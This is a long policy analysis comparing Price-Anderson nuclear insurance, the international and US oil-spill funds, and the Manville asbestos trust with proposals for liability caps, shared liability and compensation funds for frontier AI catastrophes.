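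The NRC can add newly licensed reactors to the system until 31 December 2065, and reactors already covered stay covered as long as they operate.

### What Three Mile Island tested

The largest set of claims under the act followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, which some did. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

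The insurers paid about $71 million in all. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report written for the NRC to send to Congress, divides this into $42 million for claimants and $29 million for expenses. The total was about half of the $140 million the insurers had available.

No accident has ever exceeded the private insurance, so reactor owners have never paid a retrospective premium for a major disaster. Arceneaux and colleagues write that the system worked well after Three Mile Island, and insurers did pay promptly. But the accident did not test whether dozens of companies would pay billions of dollars for damage caused by somebody else's reactor.

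The $16 billion might also be too little. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of what their most severe accidents would cost outside the plant, which range from $6 billion to $57 billion. The Fukushima accident cost far more. The money available also shrinks by about $158 million whenever a reactor leaves the scheme. Having fewer reactors lowers the chance of an accident without reducing the damage one would cause.

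### Whether reactor owners could pay

Arceneaux and colleagues tested the finances of eight reactor owners, mostly using 2018 accounts. They concluded that seven could afford a yearly charge of between $20 million and $50 million per reactor. Small companies and companies with many reactors might be unable to pay more than $50 million. The present limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of this range.

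The test has a serious weakness because it considers only one year's payment. Companies would pay a full call of $158 million per reactor over seven years, and a company that can afford one instalment may not be able to afford all seven. The test also relies on accounts from years without a nuclear disaster. Even in those years, two of the eight companies were in trouble. The utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, and a subsidiary of FirstEnergy had done so ten months earlier.

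Owners must show every year that they could pay. The NRC's *§ 140.21 Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* accepts a surety bond (an insurer's promise to pay if the owner doesn't), a letter of credit from a bank, a credit line, or government securities held in escrow. It also accepts a certified statement that the owner could produce enough cash within three months. Most owners use cash flow as their evidence, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. This is probably because the other guarantees cost money every year.

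If an owner defaults, American Nuclear Insurers advances up to $30 million per accident, little more than one reactor's yearly instalment. Exelon, the largest company in the test, had stakes equal to about 17 reactors and would have owed about $430 million a year at the present limit. For larger defaults, the regulation printed in FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements* provides for the NRC to pay the missing premiums and recover the money from the owner. So taxpayers bear much of the risk that owners can't pay, even though the premiums are meant to come from the industry.

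### Friedman's proposal for AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar obligation for frontier AI developers. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. For example, if a developer owed $30 billion and had only $20 billion in assets and insurance, its competitors would owe the remaining $10 billion. Friedman bases the proposal on the state guaranty funds that pay policyholders when an American insurance company fails.

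Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating this risk from computing power, the number of parameters in the developer's models, and revenue from AI products.

Normally, the other developers would owe nothing until the responsible company had paid all it could. This rule limits moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. But Friedman sees a danger in letting the company fail, because it might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy its technology. The law could instead set a fixed sum above which the others pay, or let an agency decide. It could also treat their payments as loans to the responsible company.

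A fixed sum would also get money to victims sooner. Working out what a bankrupt company can pay may take years, and under the exhaustion rule its competitors could refuse to contribute until the process was over.

The proposal depends on ordinary liability law, as Friedman acknowledges. If courts rarely hold developers liable, there will be few unpaid judgments for the other developers to share. A no-fault fund could avoid this problem by charging developers for the awards it approves, whether or not anyone has won in court.

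### Whether rivals would watch one another

Friedman expects developers to monitor their competitors if they have to pay for each other's disasters. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behavior in AI models. A company earns little by developing such tools for others because competitors can easily copy them, but shared liability would give it a reason to distribute them.

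The financial incentive looks fairly weak. Suppose one of five developers has a 1 percent chance per year of leaving $10 billion unpaid, which the other four would split equally. Each of the four would lose an average of $25 million a year. Inspections that halved the risk would save each of them $12.5 million a year, which would pay for some inspectors but wouldn't make a company slow down when it is competing for billions.

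Developers also already have a larger reason to watch one another than their share of the bill. Trout and colleagues argue that an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would hurt every frontier developer because they share a reputation. If a company worth $500 billion lost 10 percent of its market value after a competitor's disaster, it would lose $50 billion, or twenty times its $2.5 billion share of the bill. Adding the $2.5 billion charge probably won't make developers watch one another if the risk of that larger loss doesn't.

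The nuclear industry provides the best evidence that competitors can police each other. Its operators run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout reports that the institute once got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by sending its ignored warnings to the company's board and the NRC. Reactor owners must belong to the institute to join the industry's own insurer.

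It is less clear that shared liability produced this. Congress created the retrospective premiums in 1975, but the operators founded the institute only in 1979, after Three Mile Island. The early premium of $5 million per reactor may have been too small to matter. Trout also credits peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of new regulation. Nuclear operators also had fewer secrets to protect from each other, because many sold electricity in separate territories. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show a rival an unreleased model, so an independent inspector with a legal right of access would probably achieve more than rivals inspecting each other.

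### Collusion, careful companies and newcomers

Developers that meet to discuss safety could also use the meetings to weaken competition. An agreement to delay a dangerous model might protect the public, but it would also let every company keep selling its old model for longer. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive an antitrust case but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

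American law on this is unsettled. In February 2026, the federal antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, replied that collaboration on AI can increase competition. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026), an entry in a bill tracker, lists a Senate bill of 23 July 2026 on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models, which went to the Judiciary Committee. An exemption for sharing test results and warnings would be much safer than one that also covered prices or release dates. But the narrower exemption would rule out some of the agreements Friedman has in mind, unless a regulator approved them first.

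Shared liability can also penalize careful companies. If the four remaining developers split a $10 billion bill in proportion to their risk, and one is half as risky as each of the others, it owes about $1.4 billion while the others owe about $2.9 billion each. The smaller share rewards caution, but the careful company still has to pay for a disaster it may have had no power to prevent.

Friedman's suggested formula might not give a safer developer a discount, because it uses computing power, parameter count and revenue, which mostly measure a company's size. A developer that used more computing power for safety training could owe more. Test results would be a better basis for the discount, despite their limits.

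A new company would have to accept liability for its competitors' models, which it can't inspect. Investors might refuse to back it, especially if an equal share of the damages from one disaster would exceed its assets. Trout is not very worried about barriers to entry, citing scholars who expect AI development to become a natural monopoly anyway. Other antitrust scholars reject that forecast, and a rule that kept newcomers out would make a monopoly more likely.

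Price-Anderson exempts reactors under 100 megawatts from retrospective premiums. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, so the plant could produce 462 megawatts and owe nothing after an accident elsewhere. An AI law could similarly exempt developers below a certain revenue or charge them in proportion to their sales. But a small developer can cause a large disaster, particularly if it publishes a dangerous model that anyone can copy. The exemption should therefore cover only payments for other developers' disasters, and small developers should still have to insure against their own.

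### A $10 billion call on five developers

The nuclear system spreads a loss over 95 reactors, while an AI scheme might have only five members. The table shows what each would owe if all paid equal shares.

| Size of call | Each of 95 reactors | Each of five developers | Four developers, if one has failed | Three developers, if two have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10.5 million | $200 million | $250 million | $333 million |
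| $10 billion | $105 million | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $50 billion | $166 million (the legal maximum) | $10 billion | $12.5 billion | $16.7 billion |

If reactor owners had to pay a combined $10 billion after an accident and the owner of one reactor defaulted, the others would owe about $1 million more per reactor to cover the shortfall. If five developers split the same bill equally and one failed, each of the other four would owe $500 million more. A second failure would add more than $800 million to each remaining bill, so one bankruptcy could help cause the next.

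A small membership also makes the total collected less predictable. Suppose each member has a 90 percent chance of being able to pay, independently of the others. In either industry, the fund would collect an average of $9 billion of its $10 billion. With 95 reactors, it would nearly always collect between $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion. With four surviving developers, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one can't pay, which would leave the fund at least $2.5 billion short.

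A developer that belongs to a profitable search or advertising company could probably pay $2.5 billion out of ordinary profits, but one that still loses money would have to borrow or sell shares.

### When the disaster also hurts the payers

Assuming that members fail independently is too optimistic, because the disaster that triggers the call for payment could drive away every developer's customers at once. Businesses might suspend their AI systems while they checked for the same fault, and regulators might order some models offline. Developers would lose income just as they had to pay into the fund, and a fall in share prices would make it harder for them to raise money.

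Trout and colleagues compare this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They estimate the total economic loss at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which about $56 billion was direct loss of life and property. Much of the rest came from consumers' fear. Insurers also began excluding terrorism from their policies, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines because their loans required the cover. Trout and colleagues expect a similar retreat after an AI catastrophe. If companies refused to buy uninsured AI systems, developers whose models played no part in the catastrophe would lose sales too.

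The comparison shows how such a shock spreads, but it can't show how far AI revenue would fall. If one company's model had a flaw, some customers might switch to a competitor's model instead of giving up AI, which would make it easier for that competitor to pay. A disaster that made people distrust all advanced AI would not have this effect.

If a single market crash would leave all four surviving developers unable to pay, and the chance of that crash is 10 percent, the fund still expects $9 billion on average. But it has a 90 percent chance of receiving the full $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of receiving nothing. Nuclear owners also face some of this risk, since a severe accident could lead regulators to close other reactors. However, people would still need electricity, and some owners are regulated utilities that may be able to recover costs from their customers.

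Yearly instalments would help a developer that was short of cash for a few months. If each of the four developers owed at most $500 million a year, together they could pay off $10 billion in five years. But instalments wouldn't help a developer whose customers never came back, and spreading payments over five years gives a developer more time to fail before it has paid its share.

### What collateral and letters of credit would change

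The fund can protect itself by requiring developers to provide security in advance. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the fund on demand, even if the developer is bankrupt, and then tries to recover the money from the developer. With collateral in escrow, the developer deposits government bonds that the fund can take if the developer doesn't pay.

Suppose each of the five developers has to guarantee $2 billion, and banks charge 1 percent a year for letters of credit.

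| Guarantee | Yearly cost per developer | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow statement | Almost nothing | The fund lines up with other creditors |
| Letter of credit | $20 million | The bank pays $2 billion |
| Bonds in escrow | $160 million in lost profit | The fund takes the bonds |

When developers post security, a failed developer's share still gets paid, which changes the earlier calculation. Five letters of credit for $2 billion each provide $10 billion even if all five developers go bankrupt. If only one does, the other four don't have to raise their payments to $2.5 billion each.

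Escrow is the safest of these guarantees, but it ties up as much money as a reserve. Its main advantage over a reserve is that developers still own the bonds, which makes it harder for legislators to spend them on something else. Letters of credit are much cheaper, though a 1 percent fee may be optimistic. A bank that expected an AI disaster to ruin its customer would charge more or demand collateral. If the bank had also lent heavily to AI companies, the same disaster could weaken it, so the fund should spread the letters over several banks.

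An ordinary credit line gives less protection, because its terms may let the bank refuse to lend once the developer's finances deteriorate. Letters of credit can also fail if they expire each year and the bank declines to renew them. The fund's rules should let it collect the full $2 billion before a letter expires if the developer hasn't found a replacement.

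## Setting caps on liability and on the fund

A $2 billion letter of credit covers everything a developer might owe only if the law caps its liability at $2 billion. Price-Anderson sets such a cap for reactor owners, and many compensation funds also limit what they pay out. A cap can save a company or a fund from ruin, but somebody else has to bear the losses above it.

### Who bears the loss above a cap

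A law can cap what each claimant receives, what each company owes, or what a fund pays for one event. Suppose a faulty medical AI model injures 1,000 people, of whom 900 lose $100,000 each and 100 lose $5 million each, for a total of $590 million. Each cap below reduces what someone must pay by $400 million, but the caps differ in who bears that loss.

| Cap | Each lightly injured person gets | Each badly injured person gets | Who bears the other $400 million |
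|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per claimant | $100,000 | $1 million | The 100 badly injured people |
| $190 million for the company, with an uncapped fund behind it | $100,000 | $5 million | Everyone who pays the fund's levy |
| $190 million for the event, from all payers together | About $32,000 | About $1.6 million | All 1,000 people, in proportion to their losses |

A cap per claimant reduces payments only to the people with the worst injuries. It also doesn't limit the fund's total payout, because the number of claimants can keep growing. A cap on the company's liability protects the company, and victims lose nothing as long as a fund pays the rest. Without a fund, it works like a cap on total compensation for the event.

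A cap per event limits what the fund can owe, but the law has to define an event. If a faulty AI model gave bad advice for eight months through 40 different apps, a court could count one event or 40. With a cap of $190 million per event, the most the fund could owe would be $190 million in the first case and $7.6 billion in the second.

### How the oil spill treaties divide a loss

The treaties on tanker spills limit both what the company owes and the total compensation for a spill. According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), a tanker's owner is strictly liable for pollution damage and must have insurance if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil. In return, the treaty normally limits what the owner owes. The limits are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund that was worth $1.33 in March 2025. The owner of a ship of up to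 5,000 gross tonnage owes at most SDR 4.51 million. Each further unit of tonnage adds SDR 631, up to a maximum of SDR 89.77 million ($119 million).

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental organization in London, pay the next layers of compensation. The 1992 Fund has 122 member states and raises the total available for one spill to SDR 203 million ($270 million). The Supplementary Fund, which 33 of those states have joined, raises it to SDR 750 million ($997 million). The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 150 incidents since the system began, but as of April 2025 the Supplementary Fund had not had to pay for any spill.

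Under these limits, a $1.5 billion spill from a tanker of 42,820 gross tonnage would divide as follows:

| Payer | Coastal state in both funds | Coastal state in the 1992 Fund only |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and its insurer | $38 million | $38 million |
| 1992 Fund | $232 million | $232 million |
| Supplementary Fund | $727 million | $0 |
| Victims and their government | $503 million | $1,230 million |

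Oil importers finance both funds. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year pays a charge per tonne. A standing account pays up to SDR 4 million per spill. For anything larger, the member states open a separate account for that spill and bill the importers. They charged importers nothing in 2020 and £63 million for 2024, or about 4 pence a tonne.

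The funds can bill in stages. After the *Marine Honour* spill, member states approved £40 million but collected only £30 million at first, leaving the rest until the fund needed it. The funds also return surpluses, such as the £7.3 million left over from the *Hebei Spirit* spill. Billing after the loss suits oil importers better than it would suit AI developers, because people keep buying fuel after a spill.

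Importers pay the same amount per tonne whether their oil arrives in a new tanker or a corroded one, which is a weakness of the charge. Shipowners have taken back some of the cost through voluntary agreements. They reimburse the 1992 Fund for spills from small tankers, up to SDR 20 million, and would repay half of anything the Supplementary Fund paid.

### The *Erika* and *Prestige* spills

The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and spilled 19,800 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The compensation limit was lower then, at €184.8 million, of which the owner's insurer owed €12.8 million. Nobody knew how much hotels, oyster farmers and local councils would claim. The fund paid everyone a fraction of their claim, because paying the first claimants in full could have left too little for later ones.

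Liability Risk and Insurance's *More Erika payments* reports that the fund raised this fraction from 60 to 80 percent once tax records had clarified many small claims from the tourist trade. Almost three years after the spill, according to the IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2002), the claims office had assessed 91 percent of its 6,248 claims but had still paid only €47 million. The fund's director still thought 80 percent was the highest safe level. The IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2003) records that the member states allowed full payment in February 2003 and that it began that April.

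In the end, the claims that the fund accepted stayed below the limit. By October 2009, claimants had asked for €388.9 million and received €129.7 million, which left €55 million unspent (IOPC Funds, 2009). The French government and the oil company Total had helped by agreeing to be paid only after the other claimants. A Paris court then found Total criminally liable, and Total paid the government €153.9 million, after which the government dropped its claims against the fund. Claimants therefore waited more than three years for the last part of their money because of a cap that the fund never reached. The last lawsuit, over €87,467, lapsed only in 2015 (IOPC Funds, 2015).

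The *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002 after spilling about 63,200 tonnes of oil, and the losses far exceeded the limit on compensation. In May 2003 the fund limited payments to 15 percent of assessed losses, and the Spanish government used public money to compensate victims in full, according to IOPC Funds (2018). The court in La Coruña ordered the final distribution of the fund's money in November 2019, seventeen years after the spill.

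| | *Erika* | *Prestige* |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses | €388.9 million claimed | €1,439 million awarded |
| Limit, including the owner's share | €184.8 million | €171.5 million |
| Owner's normal limit | €12.8 million | €22.8 million |
| Share of approved losses paid | 60 percent, then 80, then 100 | 15 percent, later 15.22 |
| Who covered much of the excess | Total | Spanish taxpayers |

The Spanish award includes €554 million for environmental and moral damage, which the fund doesn't cover at all. IOPC Funds (2022) also reports that Spain's Supreme Court refused to let the shipowner limit its liability and held its insurer, the London P&I Club, liable up to its $1 billion policy limit. That limit was far more than the fund had, but the insurer was still fighting Spain and France in the English courts in 2023, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *Prestige oil spill aftermath continues to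 linger* (2023).

Governments have since raised the limits. The 1992 Fund's limit went up by half in November 2003, and the Supplementary Fund opened in 2005. A spill that caused as much pollution damage as the *Prestige* (€885 million) would now use up nearly all the money the two funds can provide together.

### Tankers without insurance

The treaties rely on an insurer to pay the owner's share, but a growing number of tankers have no reliable insurer. The IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) puts the "dark" or "shadow" fleet at roughly 600 to 1,100 vessels. Many are old, have hidden owners, and carry oil in breach of sanctions with their tracking signals switched off or falsified.

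The treaties make no exception for sanctioned ships, so the 1992 Fund normally has to pay what a missing insurer would have paid. For a tanker of 80,000 gross tonnage, that adds about $69 million to the fund's bill. The total available to victims stays the same, but oil importers pay a cost that should fall on the shipping industry. The fund has already paid such claims for a 2024 spill off Tobago from the vessel *Gulfstream*. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reports payments of about TT$44 million ($6.5 million), although investigators still don't know who really owned the vessel.

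The treaties' exclusion for acts of war is a much greater danger to victims. In June 2026 an apparent explosion crippled the *Caroline Bezengi*, a sanctioned tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, and it later ran aground off Oman. The IOPC Funds told Reuters that they would not help pay for the cleanup because the case counted as an "act of war", according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026). An official had said earlier, in Insurance Day's *Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill*, that the fund would probably pay for a spill from an uninsured tanker unless hostilities had caused it.

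*Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (FleetLeaks, 2026) reposts a commentary describing Oman's position in late August: the ship's last registered owner had dissolved in February, nobody had identified an insurer, and one risk consultant estimated the cleanup at $200 million to $500 million. To refuse payment under its war exclusion, the 1992 Fund has to prove that an act of war caused the spill, and Oman has three years to challenge it in court. *Nobody's Oil* (Karat, 2026), a blog post of 2 December, reports that the exclusion is still leaving spills from the region's wars uncompensated. If Oman won, the fund's $270 million limit would cover the lowest cleanup estimate but only about half of the highest.

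An exclusion has the same effect on victims as a cap of zero. An exclusion for acts of war would be especially hard to apply to AI, because investigators often can't establish whether a government was behind a cyberattack. An AI fund could pay victims first and resolve later whether the exclusion applied, with the state covering the cost if it did.

### The US fund and Deepwater Horizon

The United States stayed out of the international funds and passed its own law, the Oil Pollution Act, in 1990. The company responsible for a spill pays first, normally up to a limit that depends on the type of ship or installation. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund then covers approved costs that the company doesn't pay.

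A tax on each barrel of oil finances the fund. It began at 5 cents and rose to 9 cents in 2017, so the tax on a cargo as large as the *Caroline Bezengi*'s would be $72,000. Congress authorizes the tax only for limited periods and let it lapse from 1995 to early 2006, for the first two months of 2018, and for all of 2019. An extension passed in 2020 ran until the end of 2025. During a lapse, spills continue, but the fund has only its balance, interest and recoveries to draw on.

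A BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and leaked oil until July. The law made BP pay for the whole cleanup but limited its liability for other damages to $75 million. The trust fund could pay at most $1 billion for one incident. The disaster cost BP more than $60 billion, including fines and cleanup.

BP said in 2010 that it would not rely on its liability limit, and in 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent, which removes the limit under the act. BP had committed $20 billion to a claims fund after a meeting with President Obama. By November 2010 the fund had paid $2 billion to 125,000 people, according to Insurance Journal (2010), although its administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, said he had approved fewer than half of the claims. The *Erika* claimants had received far less after almost three years.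 With $20 billion committed, Feinberg had much less reason to hold back part of each award in case the money ran out.

The outcome depended on who had drilled the well. If a company worth $2 billion had caused the same damage, removing its liability limit would have bankrupted it, and its assets plus the trust fund's $1 billion would have covered a small fraction of the loss.

### Three proposals for AI disasters

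The same choice divides people who write AI liability law. Trout wants developers of frontier models to be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. Victims could sue only the developer, which would have to carry insurance. Trout would cap the developer's liability well above what it could pay from its own resources.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from July 2026, has no cap on damages. It would let victims collect full damages from any frontier developer that helped create the model, including one that had only trained an earlier version. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill exempts companies that only use or host the model, but they could still face suits under other laws. It doesn't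 require insurance or create a fund.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers by limiting their liability for catastrophic harm. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and publish safety and transparency reports. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and it would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law. OpenAI endorsed it in April 2026, while it was still a proposal, and argued for a single federal framework rather than differing state rules.

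| | Trout's proposal | Future of Life Institute's model bill | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Actual or narrowly avoided catastrophes | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major infrastructure disruption | 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Developer liable without fault | Yes | Yes | No |
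| Cap on damages | Yes, above the developer's means | None | In effect zero for a developer that meets the conditions |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No | Not among the reported terms |

The two bills use similar thresholds for opposite purposes. The hundredth death makes it easier for families to sue the developer under the model bill, but harder under SB 3444. A careless developer could therefore owe more under SB 3444 for a disaster that killed 99 people than for one that killed 100. The model bill's threshold is also a problem, because if 99 people died, their families would have to rely on ordinary liability law. A fund could avoid both problems by covering the same injuries whatever the size of the disaster.

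Under the older systems, shipowners and reactor owners got limited liability in exchange for carrying insurance and accepting claims without proof of fault. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead ask developers for reports, which may help prevent disasters but wouldn't compensate victims.

The federal government has moved both toward and away from holding developers liable. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, and a presidential task force told developers to remedy "any and all harm" from incidents (Eastland, 2026). A month later the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage developers to report incidents more freely. Eastland, in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, called this a turnaround.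 The proposal concerns action by regulators and would not cap what victims can claim in court.

Some Democrats in Congress want more liability, as Representative Lori Trahan proposes in her draft CLAIM Act. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has also published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Whether a cap makes the risk insurable

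Trout argues that without a cap on liability, developers couldn't afford the premiums. But insurers can limit what they owe without a legal cap, because every policy has its own limit. The *Prestige*'s insurer, for example, had sold a $1 billion policy to a shipowner whose treaty limit on liability was only €22.8 million. A legal cap matters when the law requires a company to insure everything it might owe, because no insurer can promise to pay an unlimited sum.

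How much a cap lowers the premium depends on how heavy-tailed the losses are. A cap makes a huge difference if the tail index is 1 or less, but hardly any if it is 1.5. Trout's argument is therefore strong only if AI losses are as heavy-tailed as nuclear and cyber losses are estimated to be.

Even with a cap, private insurers might cover only a small part of the risk. Trout mentions a cap of $200 billion, beyond which raising it would probably not make developers more careful. By comparison, nuclear insurers provide $500 million per site after nearly seventy years of experience. Trout expects governments to help with risks that private insurers won't cover.

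Making only the developer liable should also lower insurers' exposure. Otherwise a single insurer might have to pay for the same disaster under the developer's policy, the app maker's and the cloud company's. The oil treaties have a similar rule that bars claims against the crew, the pilot and the charterer, but French courts have not always applied it, and Total had to pay after the *Erika* spill. In the same case, France's highest court accepted that the rule could protect the company that had certified the ship as seaworthy, but denied the company that protection because it had been reckless.

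Concentrating liability on developers may have side effects. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could discourage open models and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer that has to pay for a hospital chatbot's mistakes might prefer to run the chatbot itself.

### Whether a cap subsidizes danger

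Critics of caps object that a company has less reason to prevent harm it won't have to pay for. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $50 billion disaster, and safety measures costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. The measures would prevent an average of $250 million of harm a year, so they are worth their cost to the public. But the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion in assets, so the measures would save it an average of at most $100 million a year, which is less than they cost.

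| Liability rule | Most that the developer or its insurer pays | Developer's yearly saving from the safety measures | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion cap | $5 billion | $25 million | No |
| No cap and no insurance | $20 billion, then bankruptcy | $100 million | No |
| $50 billion cap with full compulsory insurance | $50 billion | $250 million, through lower premiums | Yes |

The low cap is a subsidy that leaves victims or taxpayers with an expected loss of $450 million a year. But unlimited liability without insurance still leaves them with an expected loss of $300 million a year, because bankruptcy limits what the developer pays. Trout makes the same point in defense of a high cap. Character.ai may be a real example of this problem. Kahn's newsletter also reported in October 2026 that the chatbot company, which several families had sued over harm to their children, had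 filed for bankruptcy.

In this example, the developer buys the safety measures only if it or its insurer would have to pay at least $30 billion. The amount of money available to pay damages therefore matters more than whether the law calls liability unlimited. The Future of Life Institute's bill would improve on the second row if several wealthy developers had contributed to the same model, because victims could collect from all of them. If one developer had built the model alone, victims could collect only from that developer's assets.

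The result in the third row depends on insurers noticing the safety measures and cutting the premium. If they charge every developer the same, compulsory insurance pays victims but gives developers no reason to be careful. The result also depends on insurers being willing to sell $50 billion of cover. If they offered only $5 billion and the legislature set the cap to match, the result would be the one in the first row.

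Trout's $200 billion figure rests more on judgment than on evidence. Trout expects a higher cap to make companies do less rather than take more care, and sees this as a drawback because frontier AI could bring large benefits. People who think developers are moving too fast would welcome it. Evidence about insurance wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about the value of more AI.

The oil treaties partly support the critics. The *Prestige* owner's normal limit was less than 2 percent of the losses the court awarded. The limit depended on the ship's size, so a carefully maintained tanker of the same tonnage would have had the same one. Owners can lose the limit if they cause damage recklessly, but two spills are too few to show how much this threat, or the limit itself, changed anyone's behavior.

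Insurers can't price a policy if a recklessness exception may let a court remove the cap years later. An AI law could remove the cap for the reckless developer but keep it for the insurer. With a $30 billion cap, the insurer would owe at most $30 billion, and the reckless developer would owe the rest out of its own assets. The law should also raise the cap automatically. Shipowners' limits, which are set in SDR, haven't changed since November 2003, and a fixed dollar limit for AI developers could become trivial much sooner as their revenue and user numbers grow.

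## Sharing too little money among claimants

When approved claims exceed a fund's cap or its available cash, the fund cannot pay everyone in full. It can pay claims in the order they arrived until the money runs out, or pay everyone the same fraction of their claim (pro-rata payment). It can also pay for the most serious injuries first, or pay a small instalment now and more later if money remains.

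### Four ways to divide $2.5 billion

Suppose a trust holds $2.5 billion, just enough for the 100,000 claims of $25,000 that it expects. Then 500,000 claims arrive, worth $12.5 billion. (The example ignores interest and running costs.)

If a trust has $2.5 billion and owes $25,000 to each of 500,000 claimants, it can pay only a fifth of what it owes. Paying in full in order of filing gives 100,000 people $25,000 each and the other 400,000 nothing. Paying everyone 20 percent gives each person $5,000. In practice, trustees usually discover the shortfall after they have started paying claims. If they have already paid the first 50,000 in full, half the money has gone to a tenth of the claimants, and the other 450,000 get about 11 percent, or $2,778 each.

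Claims also differ in severity. Suppose the average of $25,000 comes from 50,000 cancer claims worth $100,000 each and 450,000 claims for milder illness worth about $16,700 each.

| Rule | Cancer claim | Milder claim | Reward for filing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of filing | $100,000 or nothing | $16,700 or nothing | Very large |
| 20 percent for all | $20,000 | $3,333 | None, if the percentage never changes |
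| Cancer first | $50,000 | Nothing | None, if the trust waits to count the cancers |
| 35 percent for cancer, 10 percent for the rest | $35,000 | $1,667 | None, if the percentages never change |
| 10 percent now, the rest later | $10,000, then $10,000 | $1,667, then $1,667 | Small |

Paying claims in the order they are filed is quick and favors the people who have waited longest. But when a disease develops slowly, the filing date mostly reflects when someone fell ill, which is a poor reason to give one person $100,000 and another nothing. Paying in this order also makes lawyers race to file, and they submit some claims without checking them properly.

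Paying cancer claims first sends money where the need is greatest. But a man too breathless to work would get nothing if his disease wasn't cancer, and a doctor's choice of diagnosis could change a claimant's payment by $50,000. Paying every claimant a percentage, with a larger one for cancer, reduces both problems.

Paying in instalments protects late claimants if the forecast is wrong. A first payment of 10 percent would let the trust pay everyone the same share even if a million claims came in. But people who are already ill must wait for the rest of their money, and some will die before the second instalment.

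### How the Manville trust ran out of cash

Johns-Manville, once the dominant American asbestos producer, went bankrupt in 1982. Its reorganization plan moved all asbestos injury claims to a new trust, which opened in November 1988. The trust received company stock, debt, insurance money and cash, which Austern (2002) valued at $2.05 billion in total.

*In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (United States District Court, E. and S.D. New York, 1995) records the plan's forecast of 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's life, at an average of $25,000 each, rising 4 percent a year. By the end of March 1990, sixteen months after opening, the trust had received more than 140,000 claims. The 14,000 it settled in 1989 cost an average of over $40,000 each.

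The backlog created further costs. Claimants could sue if the trust took longer than 120 days, and other asbestos companies could pull it into their own lawsuits. By spring 1990 the trust was a party to more than 90,000 cases and on course to spend over $52 million a year on outside lawyers. It was also short of cash, because much of its wealth was in stock and in bonds that paid out slowly until 2014.

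In July and August 1990, judges stopped nearly all payments, with exceptions for people in urgent medical need or extreme hardship. That November a court-appointed investigator called the trust "deeply insolvent". It had paid $679 million to about 15,700 people.

### The court's reorganization

The judges approved a new plan in 1991, but an appeals court overturned it in 1992 because claimants with conflicting interests lacked separate representatives. The final settlement came in January 1995, more than four years after payments stopped. It assigned a value to each disease, paid each claimant 10 percent of that value, and kept the trust out of nearly all lawsuits.

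The trust estimated what would happen with and without the settlement:

| Projection for 1988–2049 | With the settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims paid | 503,921, at a fraction of their value | 71,641, mostly in full |
| Claims never paid | 0 | 432,280 |
| Total paid to claimants | $5.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Money runs out | 2049 | 2000 |

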